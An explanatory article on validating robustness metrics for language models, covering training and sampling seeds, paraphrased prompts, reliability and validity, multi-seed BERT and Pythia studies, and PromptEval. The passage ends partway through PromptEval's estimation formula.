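# Validating robustness metrics for language models across seeds and paraphrased prompts

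## What a robustness metric measures and what it takes to validate one

A robustness metric is a number that summarizes how little a language model's results change under variations that should not matter. Researchers test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks (items) with known correct answers. They usually report the percentage of items the model got right. That percentage depends partly on chance, because each question could have been worded in many other ways and a random number generator determined which of several plausible answers the model produced. Changing the wording or the random numbers may change the percentage, or it may change which items the model gets right while the percentage stays the same.

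Most researchers treat robustness as separate from skill. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) defines it as relative insensitivity to variants of the input that keep its meaning, and notes that a model can be robust and still perform poorly. For example, a model that answers "B" to every question is perfectly robust. Robustness can't be observed directly. A metric has to estimate it from a few wordings and runs (a run is one generation of an answer to one prompt), so it can be wrong. Validating the metric means collecting evidence that it measures robustness accurately. Builders of language-model benchmarks do this kind of validation unevenly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 such benchmarks and found that 53.4% offered evidence that they measured what they set out to measure,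 and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Three kinds of seed

A seed is the starting number from which a computer generates its random choices, and the same seed reproduces the same choices. Papers on language models use "seed" by itself to mean three different things.

A training seed fixes the random choices of training, such as the model's initial weights and the order of the training data, so a new seed yields a different model. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats these two sources of noise separately. It defines seed noise as the standard deviation of final scores across training runs that differ in initialization, and estimates the noise from data order in the same way.

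A sampling seed fixes the random choices made while a trained model generates an answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), so repeated runs should produce the same output.

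Then there are seeds that pick the test items, for instance which 100 questions a researcher draws from a pool of several thousand.

Confusing training seeds with sampling seeds can lead to a wrong conclusion. In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) trained a model by the same method with three training seeds, and the resulting copies scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. When only the sampling seed changed for a single trained copy, the spread on large test sets was typically about 0.006. An error bar built from sampling seeds would describe that copy well but be almost useless for judging the training method. The paper estimates that training seeds caused roughly fifty times as much variation as sampling seeds, but this ratio does not carry over to other methods. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*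 (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points across sampling seeds and 0.3 points across three trainings, so the two sources of variation are about the same size there.

Greedy decoding does not solve the problem of variation between runs. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that its spread of zero doesn't show how precisely we know the average. The spread isn't always zero, either. When they repeated a greedy test with identical prompts, the scores differed slightly because the way the server grouped requests altered the arithmetic enough to change the choice between nearly tied tokens. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy also differed between computing clusters when the seeds and settings were the same.

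Rerunning a test on the same items also doesn't show how much the score depends on which items were chosen. If a model would get a share $p$ of all items of that kind right, its score on $n$ randomly drawn ones has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p = 0.75$, that is about 7 percentage points with 40 items and 1.4 with 1,000. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, reports three runs of one model, with standard deviations below half a point on every task checked. It warns against using those figures to judge differences between models, because all three runs used the same items.

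Which source of variance is largest seems to depend on the setting. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied one source at a time, with 200 seeds for each, on five machine-learning tasks. Resampling the data produced the most variance, and initialization generally produced less than half as much. However, their resampling changed both the training and test examples, so it doesn't isolate the effect of which test items were drawn. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), by contrast, the spread across training seeds was about twice the ±3.4 points attributed to the particular 1,000 items drawn. Estimating how much each source contributes to the total variance (the variance components) requires an experiment that varies several sources together.

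### Rewording the instruction, rewording the question

A prompt usually has two parts, an instruction ("choose the correct option and end with its letter") and the question. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) paired the same questions with ten different instructions. In a separate test, they kept the prompt fixed and used five different sampling seeds. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded the questions themselves. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also reworded the questions, on six benchmarks, and most models scored lower on the new wordings than on the originals.

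Which formulas make sense depends on the design, because one instruction applies to every item in the test, while each paraphrase of a question applies only to that question.

### The common metrics on one small example

Suppose two models, X and Y, take a test of four multiple-choice items. Each item comes with three differently worded instructions, and each model answers every prompt twice. Each cell gives the first run's answer, then the second's.

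| Item (correct answer) | X, wording 1 | X, wording 2 | X, wording 3 | Y, wording 1 | Y, wording 2 | Y, wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | A, A | A, A | A, A | A, A | A, A | A, A |
| 2 (C) | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, B |
| 3 (B) | B, B | B, B | B, B | B, B | B, A | D, B |
| 4 (D) | B, B | B, B | B, A | D, A | A, D | A, D |

Let $y_{iw}$ be a model's answer to item $i$ under wording $w$, and let $c_{iw}$ equal 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With $N$ items and $W$ wordings, accuracy under one wording is $a_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_{iw}$. The common metrics can all be computed from these quantities, here separately for each run.

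| Metric | Formula | X, run 1 | X, run 2 | Y, run 1 | Y, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | $\bar a = \frac{1}{W}\sum_w a_w$ | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Standard deviation | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{W}\sum_w (a_w-\bar a)^2}$ | 0 | 0 | 20.4 points | 0 |
| Range | $\max_w a_w - \min_w a_w$ | 0 | 0 | 50 points | 0 |
| Worst case | $\min_w a_w$ | 75% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Answered identically under every wording | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_{i1}=\dots=y_{iW}]$ | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
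| Correct under every wording | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \prod_w c_{iw}$ | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

Mean accuracy does not distinguish the two models. X answers three items correctly and the fourth incorrectly under every wording, while Y can answer any of the four correctly, depending on the wording and the run. Faghih and colleagues estimate a model's best possible performance by giving credit for each item it answers correctly under at least one wording. Y scores 100% on this measure and X scores 75%, which reverses the ranking.

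In its second run, Y scores 75% under all three wordings, so its standard deviation and range are both zero, yet it gives the same answer under every wording to only one item in four. The errors fall on different items each time, but their number stays the same. Real models show something similar across training seeds. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained five copies of the language model RoBERTa-large on COPA, a test of cause and effect with two options per item. The copies averaged 73.2% accuracy, but pairs of copies agreed on an average of only 67.6% of the items.

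In its second run, X gives a different wrong answer to item 4, which lowers the share of items answered identically but doesn't change the share answered correctly. Whether that should count against X depends on what the metric is for. The change matters to a user who wants predictable behavior, but hardly matters to one who only wants correct answers.

If the three columns held paraphrases of each question instead of three shared instructions, "wording 1" of item 3 would have nothing in common with "wording 1" of item 4, and the order of the columns within a row would be arbitrary. Swapping the first and third paraphrases of item 3 in Y's first run would change the accuracies from 100%, 75% and 50% to 75% each. The standard deviation would drop from 20.4 points to zero even though the model's answers were the same. The last two metrics in the table would not change. *RoParQ* (2025), which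 rewords questions, avoids the problem by computing accuracy for the three versions of each question and taking the standard deviation within that question.

All-or-nothing shares fall as wordings are added, so a figure based on three wordings is not comparable with one based on ten. If a model answers an item correctly 90% of the time, independently under each wording, it gets all of 3 wordings right 73% of the time, all of 10 right 35% of the time, and all of 24 right 8% of the time. Extra wordings also can never raise the worst case or narrow the range. The score pass^k, which requires all $k$ repeated runs to be right, falls in the same way as $k$ grows. Nalbandyan and colleagues use a softer score, the consistency rate, which is the share of all pairs of answers to the same item that match. Adding wordings does not by itself lower this rate. Y's consistency rate is 67% on its first run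 and 50% on its second.

A last group of metrics compares the original wording with its variants. Performance drop rate is $1 - s'/s$, where $s$ is the score on the original and $s'$ the average score on the variants. Ackerman and colleagues object that it is lopsided: a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives 0.875, and the same change in reverse gives −7. It is also undefined when the model fails the original and passes some variants. They propose Cohen's $h$, a standard statistic for the difference between two proportions:

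$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{s'} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{s}$$

The same fall gives −1.57 and the same rise gives +1.57.

### Rank correlation

Many validation studies ask whether two sets of numbers put models in the same order. A rank correlation answers with a figure from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). Spearman's version, written ρ, takes the difference $d$ between each model's two ranks:

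$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If two rankings put four models in the orders 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 3, 4, the squared rank differences add up to 2 and Spearman's ρ is 0.8. Kendall's τ is based on pairs of models. Five of the six pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is not, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

With only four models, a rank correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence of agreement, because 4 of the 24 possible orders reach 0.8 or better, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in six. Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether scores rise or fall overall. Rewording questions lowered most models' scores in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* but, according to Faghih and colleagues' account of it, largely preserved the ranking. A largely preserved ranking is enough for choosing among models, but not for estimating how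 often the chosen model will fail.

### What a validation has to establish

The vocabulary for judging a measuring instrument, mainly the terms reliability and validity, comes from psychology and education. A standard reference in those fields is the American Educational Research Association's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last updated in 2014.

Reliability is how closely a metric's value repeats when someone measures it again with other seeds, wordings or items. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between repeated runs of the same test, as when someone steps off a bathroom scale and straight back on. Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between different versions of a test. For example, a learner should get about the same mark on two driving-theory exams with different questions written to the same plan. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) apply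 both ideas to language models in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, where retesting means running the same prompt again and a parallel form is a prompt with irrelevant details changed. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) makes the same comparison.

These two works apply the checks to a model's answers, but validating a robustness metric requires applying them to the metric's own scores. A model whose accuracy changes sharply with wording is unstable, but the metric measuring that change is reliable if it gives the same result on each new set of wordings. In the invented example, the second run serves as a retest. The share of items answered identically fell by 25 points for both models, so X stayed ahead of Y. The standard deviation differed widely between the models in the first run but was equal in the second. Four items are too few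 to prove anything, but a real study would look for the same pattern.

*The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) ran such a check on metrics of stereotyping. It drew two random subsets of the available paraphrases, computed each metric on both, and compared how the two subsets ranked the stereotypes, repeating the draw 200 times. The average Spearman correlation was between 0.6 and 0.7, which the paper calls only moderate. A subset gives a noisier score than the full collection, so the full metric is probably somewhat more reliable than these correlations suggest.

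Validity is how far a metric measures what its makers say it measures. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) repeats the rule that validity requires reliability but reliability does not guarantee validity. A scale that always reads two kilograms heavy, for example, is perfectly reliable but not valid. For a robustness metric, the most obvious threat to validity is a variation that changes the task. If a paraphrase alters the correct answer, a model that answers both versions correctly will look fragile. Instructions can also change the task. One of the ten prompts in *SCORE* told models to reply with a single letter and nothing else, and accuracy dropped sharply for every model on two benchmarks. *SCORE* calls the effect curious and leaves that prompt out of further analysis. But forbidding written reasoning arguably makes a hard question harder, in which case the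 prompt never belonged in the set. If it did belong, leaving it out hid the worst case from that analysis.

A metric can pass these checks and still be redundant with accuracy. More accurate models have fewer errors that can vary, so accuracy alone produces some consistency. At 75% accuracy, for example, three independent tries all succeed 42% of the time. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, found that performance explained 92.4% of the variation in the share of items that models answered identically under every condition. But Nalbandyan and colleagues report that two versions of Llama 70B had similar consistency rates on a hard multiple-choice benchmark, 72% and 70.8%, although their mean accuracies differed by 6.6 points. Psychologists would ask for evidence that a metric agrees with other measures of the same thing, and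 that it does not merely track measures of something else. The first kind of evidence is easier to get. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for testing the personality traits that models display, correlated its two new consistency metrics with two established ones, checked that their results were repeatable, and showed that they distinguished two experimental conditions. Agreement with older metrics is only as convincing as the evidence behind those metrics, and none of the three experiments compares the new metrics with plain accuracy.

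Turning a robustness score into a verdict, such as "robust enough to use", requires a cutoff, and the cutoff needs a reason. Cohen's $h$ has conventional labels for small, medium and large differences. Ackerman and colleagues count this as an advantage and suggest that a user might call a model non-robust once the difference is "small" or greater. But the labels are general statistical rules of thumb. They don't reflect how much harm a changed answer could do, which surely differs between a film recommendation and a drug dose.

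Predictive validity, or how well a score forecasts results on data not used to compute it, is the hardest property to show. It is especially demanding to show on a novel distribution, where the tasks, wordings or conditions differ systematically from the ones behind the score. Mikaelson and colleagues argue that if a model's results on a benchmark are unstable, they will not predict its behavior even within that narrow test. Stable results, however, do not establish how the model will behave outside the benchmark. To find out, a researcher has to compute the metric on one set of tasks and wordings, collect results on another, and check whether the metric improves on a forecast based on accuracy alone.

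## One hundred fine-tuning runs of BERT: equal test scores, unequal generalization

A model's good robustness score may come from the training method or from luck in that one training run. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model with other seeds and repeat the test. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, did this with 100 copies of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, which labels text rather than writing it. Newer models have replaced BERT, but few groups could afford to train 100 copies of a current one.

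Models like BERT first learn from a large body of general text (pre-training), then adapt to one task through a shorter round of training on labeled examples (fine-tuning). McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier that sits on top of BERT and produces the label.

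### Two tests of the same skill

The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The training examples came from the MNLI collection. In one pair, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". For the standard test, McCoy and colleagues used MNLI's development set, 9,815 pairs not used in training. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs.

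The second test, HANS, contains sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This works for the MNLI pair "Finally she turned back to him" and "She turned to him", but not for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. On pairs of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. HANS has only two labels, so guessing would give 50%. Most copies scored lower because they kept answering that the second sentence followed.

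The table gives the results for the five kinds of pair in which the words overlap but the conclusion is false.

| Kind of pair | First sentence | False conclusion | Lowest copy | Mean | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
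| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The copies agreed closely on the passive sentences, but only because nearly all of them failed.

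The standard score could not show these differences because the development set resembles the training set. A shortcut that works on one works about equally well on the other, so a copy that relies on word overlap can score the same as a copy that has learned some grammar. If 1% of the development pairs had a swapped subject and object, the gap between the worst and best copies on those pairs would change the overall score by only 0.66 points, which would be hard to notice in a range of 1.2 points.

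McCoy and colleagues think the runs probably generalize differently because many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and small random differences determine which one each run reaches. They didn't test this explanation directly. They suggest using training sets that cover more kinds of sentence and models with stronger built-in biases toward some rules over others.

Swapping the doctor and the lawyer changes the correct answer, so HANS does not measure robustness to irrelevant changes. But copies with equal accuracy may also differ in robustness.

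### Separating real differences from test-set noise

Copies trained with different seeds would get somewhat different scores even if they were all equally good. Every test has borderline items, and each copy gets some of them right and others wrong by chance. On a short test, these chance differences don't average out. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, worked out how to subtract their effect from the spread in scores.

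The method needs many copies and a record of which items each one got wrong. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of copies that fail item $i$, and let $V$ be the variance of the test score across copies. If an error on one item told us nothing about errors on the others, the score would behave like the average of $n$ separate coin flips, each with its own bias, and its variance would be $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. Any variance beyond that means that some copies fail many items together, so they really are worse. The estimate of the real variance is

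$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(V - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

Its square root is the distribution-wise standard deviation, which is how much the copies' scores would vary on an unlimited supply of items of the same kind. For example, if every copy has a 20% chance of failing each of 100 items, their scores will have a standard deviation of 4 points even though no copy is better than any other. If the observed standard deviation is 5 points, subtracting the variances (25 − 16 = 9) gives a distribution-wise standard deviation of about 3 points.

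Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, with a test set of 1,725 pairs. The observed standard deviation was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large, and the distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.21 for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large. Real differences between runs therefore made up about 7% of the observed variance for BERT-base and about 86% for BERT-large.

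Training several copies of BERT-base and keeping the best gained almost nothing. The top 15% of copies on a separate validation set beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test set. With BERT-large, choosing among copies would help. However, no seed appears to be good in general. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* tested a common belief among researchers that seed 42 works especially well, and found no seed that did consistently better across its tasks.

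By the same reasoning, the HANS differences are real. The standard deviation on the swapped sentences was 17 points. With a mean of 19%, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most about 4 points, even if HANS had only 100 such pairs.

Jordan also found that real differences between image classifiers grow when the test departs from the training data. Among 1,000 copies of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan doesn't know why. A copy's accuracy on one unusual test was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. Accuracy on sketches explained 14% of the variation in accuracy on a second set that also contained many sketches, but almost none of the variation on a third set that did not. If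 language models behave similarly, a copy that does unusually well for its recipe on one robustness test may be only average on the next.

It matters little which random choice the seed changes. Jordan multiplied a single starting weight in an image classifier by 1.001, and after a long training run the altered copy disagreed with the original on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for two copies with different seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a similar pattern in a language model with 300 million parameters (adjustable weights). The standard deviation in loss, the model's prediction error, was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. If the two contributions were independent, they would have combined to about 0.0105. Each measured standard deviation comes from only five training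 runs, but holding one source of randomness fixed seems to remove much less variation than one would expect.

### Repeating the pre-training

McCoy and colleagues suspected that their copies would have differed even more if they had repeated the pre-training as well. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the pre-training of a different family of models, though they did not use HANS. They trained 45 new versions of Pythia, a set of open language models, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the original models, there were ten copies of each size. A new seed changed both the initial weights and how the training text was divided into batches.

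Average accuracy was similar across seeds, except for two of the ten copies with 410 million parameters. These two had sudden jumps in their training loss and ended up as outliers in accuracy. The bad copies could be identified from statistics of their weights, but a reliable forecast needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to save much money.

Copies with similar accuracy again gave different answers. Agreement between copies, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement), settled at about 0.5. If chance alone would produce 25% agreement on four-option questions, two copies with this κ choose the same answer about 63% of the time. Scores on gender bias tests varied a great deal between seeds, which Van der Wal and colleagues attribute to the tests' poor reliability and not to real differences in bias. Researchers could check part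 of that explanation with Jordan's formula, which removes the noise caused by having few items but can't correct for badly written ones.

Some skills are closer to all-or-nothing. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 small models per setting to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Most of the six-layer models scored 100% but some scored 0%, so an average score would not describe any of these models.

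The same group then reset the last layer of Qwen2.5, an existing language model, to random weights and trained the model further, again with 80 seeds. In the version with 500 million parameters, the training losses formed one smooth cluster, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The version with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same data, had no cluster near 0%. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect of size in the Pythia copies. Some of the smaller ones never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten copies at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did. Larger models seem to learn any given skill more reliably. Seeds would then matter most for skills that are barely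 within a model's reach, and larger models presumably have such skills too.

### Larger and newer models

The early finding holds in part for models with billions of parameters, though their broad averages are often steady across seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds, and its average over several tasks stayed between 54.0 and 54.5. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, scores varied by 1.6 points, and the estimated effect of the training method ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. With one seed, the researchers could have reported either that the method hurt grammar or that it helped. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think by two methods, with three seeds each. Each method's average over four sets of competition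 mathematics problems varied by at most 1.5 points across seeds.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, went further and pre-trained ten models of 7 billion parameters that differed only in their initial weights. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 items, and 2.15 on COPA, which has 100. Noise from the small number of items could explain all of the COPA figure. On Big Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the standard deviation was 0.87 points, but independent errors would produce at most about 0.55, so some of those differences are probably real.

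Other recent results vary much more between training runs. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that initialization and data order can change accuracy by 2 to 4 points in 1.3-billion-parameter models, enough to hide most differences between designs. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents tried to improve Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. Most standard deviations over three training seeds were between one and three points, but one reached 5.6 in mathematics and another reached 6.9 in coding.

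The largest model here is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with about 35 billion parameters. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned it three times to reason in Greek, and the copies scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. All three almost always reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long, but the share of answers that lacked the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%. A training method can evidently make one behavior consistent across runs while another varies widely, so a small spread in accuracy or style doesn't guarantee a small spread in robustness. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) provides weaker evidence for this, since its scores for human-like cognitive biases varied somewhat more across three fine-tuning seeds than its MMLU scores did.

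### Why developers rarely retrain the largest models

Cost discourages developers from training with many seeds. Ten seeds require ten training runs, and a developer who can pay for ten would usually prefer to train one larger model. Outsiders can't repeat the training of a closed model because they lack its data and code. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters for lack of computing power. *ReScraper* (2026) used five seeds for a model with 400 million parameters but didn't use multiple seeds for larger models, which it describes as common practice. In November 2026, *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) called independent seeds uncommon in comparisons at its scale. It cited two studies that trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters only once per method. It used three seeds for nearly all of its own models,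 which had up to 3.1 billion parameters, and in one setting one of the three training runs broke down.

A developer can estimate ordinary seed noise from a single training run. *Signal and Noise* trained twenty models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that were noisy across these models were also noisy across the last few saved versions of a single run ($R^2$ of 0.82 for initialization and 0.86 for data order). However, this method probably wouldn't catch the kind of split that Zhao and colleagues observed, because a model that has settled on the wrong rule by the end of training may apply it consistently in all of those versions.

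Three seeds are also too few to measure the spread well. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from its three copies, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Three seeds can also easily miss rare failures. If one training in five goes wrong, as with the largest PolyPythias models, three trainings will all look normal about half the time.

### What one trained copy can tell

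People who use a released model use one particular trained copy, so a robustness score measured on that copy is direct evidence of how robust their model is, provided that the test has enough items, wordings and repeated runs. The BERT copy that got 66% of the swapped sentences right was better at them than the copy that got none, even if the difference came from luck in training.

A single copy's score is very little evidence about the recipe, because the difference in accuracy on swapped sentences between two BERT copies from the same recipe has a standard deviation of about 24 points. If a researcher trained one copy with a new robustness method and one without it, a 20-point gain on those sentences could easily be due to chance. With the spread measured for the Greek model, a researcher would need about 11 training runs per method to have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of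 6.3 points, and about 40 per method for a difference of 3.2 points.

A model's robustness score also doesn't automatically carry over to models fine-tuned from it. All 100 of McCoy's copies started from the same pre-trained weights and were fine-tuned on the same examples, yet their scores ranged from 0% to 66%. A company that fine-tunes an open model therefore has to measure robustness again on its own version.

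## PromptEval: estimating scores over hundreds of prompts at the cost of a few

Most benchmarks, such as MMLU, test a model with the same instruction for every item. MMLU has about 14,000 items, so the choice of items adds little error. At 75% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.4 points. But adding items doesn't reduce the error that comes from testing only one instruction. If a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points across reasonable instructions, the score from one randomly chosen instruction will typically miss the average by about 3 points. The size of this error can't be estimated from a single score, because measuring the spread takes at least two instructions.

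### Two early measurements of the spread

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tests formatting alone. It uses a grammar, a set of rules that generates different layouts for the same prompt, to vary the punctuation after a label such as "Passage", the spaces and line breaks between parts, the capitalization, and the numbering of the options. The wording of the instruction and labels stays the same, so there is little doubt that the meaning does too. The paper's tool, FormatSpread, estimates the spread, which is the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy across layouts.

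With ten random layouts for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points. The models were mostly versions of Llama 2 and Falcon, which are now old. The spread reached 76 points for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and, in a wider search over 320 layouts, almost 88 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. These are extremes from many tasks, so the median is a better guide to what a user could expect. In a task of sorting passages into four kinds of stereotype, just removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

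Layout also affected which model scored higher. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 led by at least 2 points under one layout, the other led by at least 2 points under a different layout 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 items, so a researcher who had used only one layout would have had no reason to doubt the result.

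Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. When the software required the model's text to begin with the expected answer, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with only 11% when it compared the probabilities the model assigned to the allowed answers. The spread in scores based on matching text therefore partly reflects whether the model writes its answer in the expected form.

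In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of task instructions. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write new instructions for 25 tasks, ten from LMentry (a set of simple word puzzles) and fifteen from BIG-bench Hard. An annotator discarded the faulty instructions, leaving about 240 per task for LMentry and 175 for BIG-bench Hard. They tested sixteen open models on LMentry and eleven on BIG-bench Hard, with up to 100 items per task. A further 14 tasks used instructions written by people, and a smaller test covered four OpenAI models. The study collected about 6.5 million answers in total.

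In instructions that asked for a word without a certain letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points and raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model of the same family, by 46. On a BIG-bench Hard task, one model ranked first of eleven under one instruction and ninth under another. In 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of instructions produced rankings with a negative Kendall's τ, meaning that they disagreed about the order of most pairs of models. However, 175 instructions form more than 15,000 pairs, so the lowest τ among them is bound to be far below the typical value.

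Mizrahi and colleagues argue that different users need different summaries. A developer who will build one fixed instruction into a product cares about the model's best score, while a company presenting a new model should report the average. For applications in which users write their own prompts, they propose a combined score:

$$\text{combined} = \text{max} \times \bigl(1 - (\text{max} - \text{average})\bigr)$$

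On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7b had a maximum of 0.74 and an average of 0.17, which gives a combined score of 0.32. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, later adopted all three summaries.

With only 100 items, luck can inflate the maximum score across instructions. If a model had a 50% chance of getting each item right under every one of 200 instructions, the highest-scoring instruction would still get about 64%. For this reason, Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to retest the chosen instruction on new items. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed between evaluations, especially on small budgets. It suggests subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each prompt's score before picking the highest.

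### How PromptEval fills in the grid

Few research groups can collect millions of answers for every new model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed PromptEval, which uses a small fraction of those answers to estimate a model's accuracy under every prompt in a large pool.

The results form a grid with one row for each of $W$ prompts and one column for each of $N$ items. Each cell holds $c_{iw}$, which as before is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average of a row is that prompt's accuracy, $a_w$. An MMLU subject has about 250 items on average, so filling its grid for 100 prompts takes about 25,000 answers, whereas a conventional evaluation fills only one row.

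PromptEval spreads answers roughly evenly across prompts and across items. At each step, it picks one of the prompts with the fewest answers so far and pairs it with one of the least-used items that this prompt has not yet had. Drawing 200 prompt-item pairs at random would leave about 13 of 100 prompts with no answers.

The obvious next step would be to average each prompt's answers. With 200 answers and 100 prompts, though, each prompt has only two, so its estimated accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A prompt that happened to get two easy items would look excellent. PromptEval corrects for this with a model from item response theory, the branch of statistics that test makers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, each prompt has a parameter $\theta_w$ for how well it works and each item has a parameter $\beta_i$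 for how hard it is:

$$P(c_{iw}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_w-\beta_i)}}$$

If the two parameters are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% if the prompt's parameter is larger by 1 and falls to 27% if it is smaller by 1. The software uses ordinary logistic regression to find the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable, which a laptop can do in seconds. Each answer helps estimate both a prompt's parameter and an item's, so answers under one prompt improve the estimates for the others.

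PromptEval then keeps the observed cells and fills the empty ones with predicted probabilities. The estimated accuracy of a prompt is

$$\hat a_w = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i\ \text{observed}} c_{iw} + \sum_{i\ \text{missing}} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat\theta_w-\hat\beta_i)}}\right)$$

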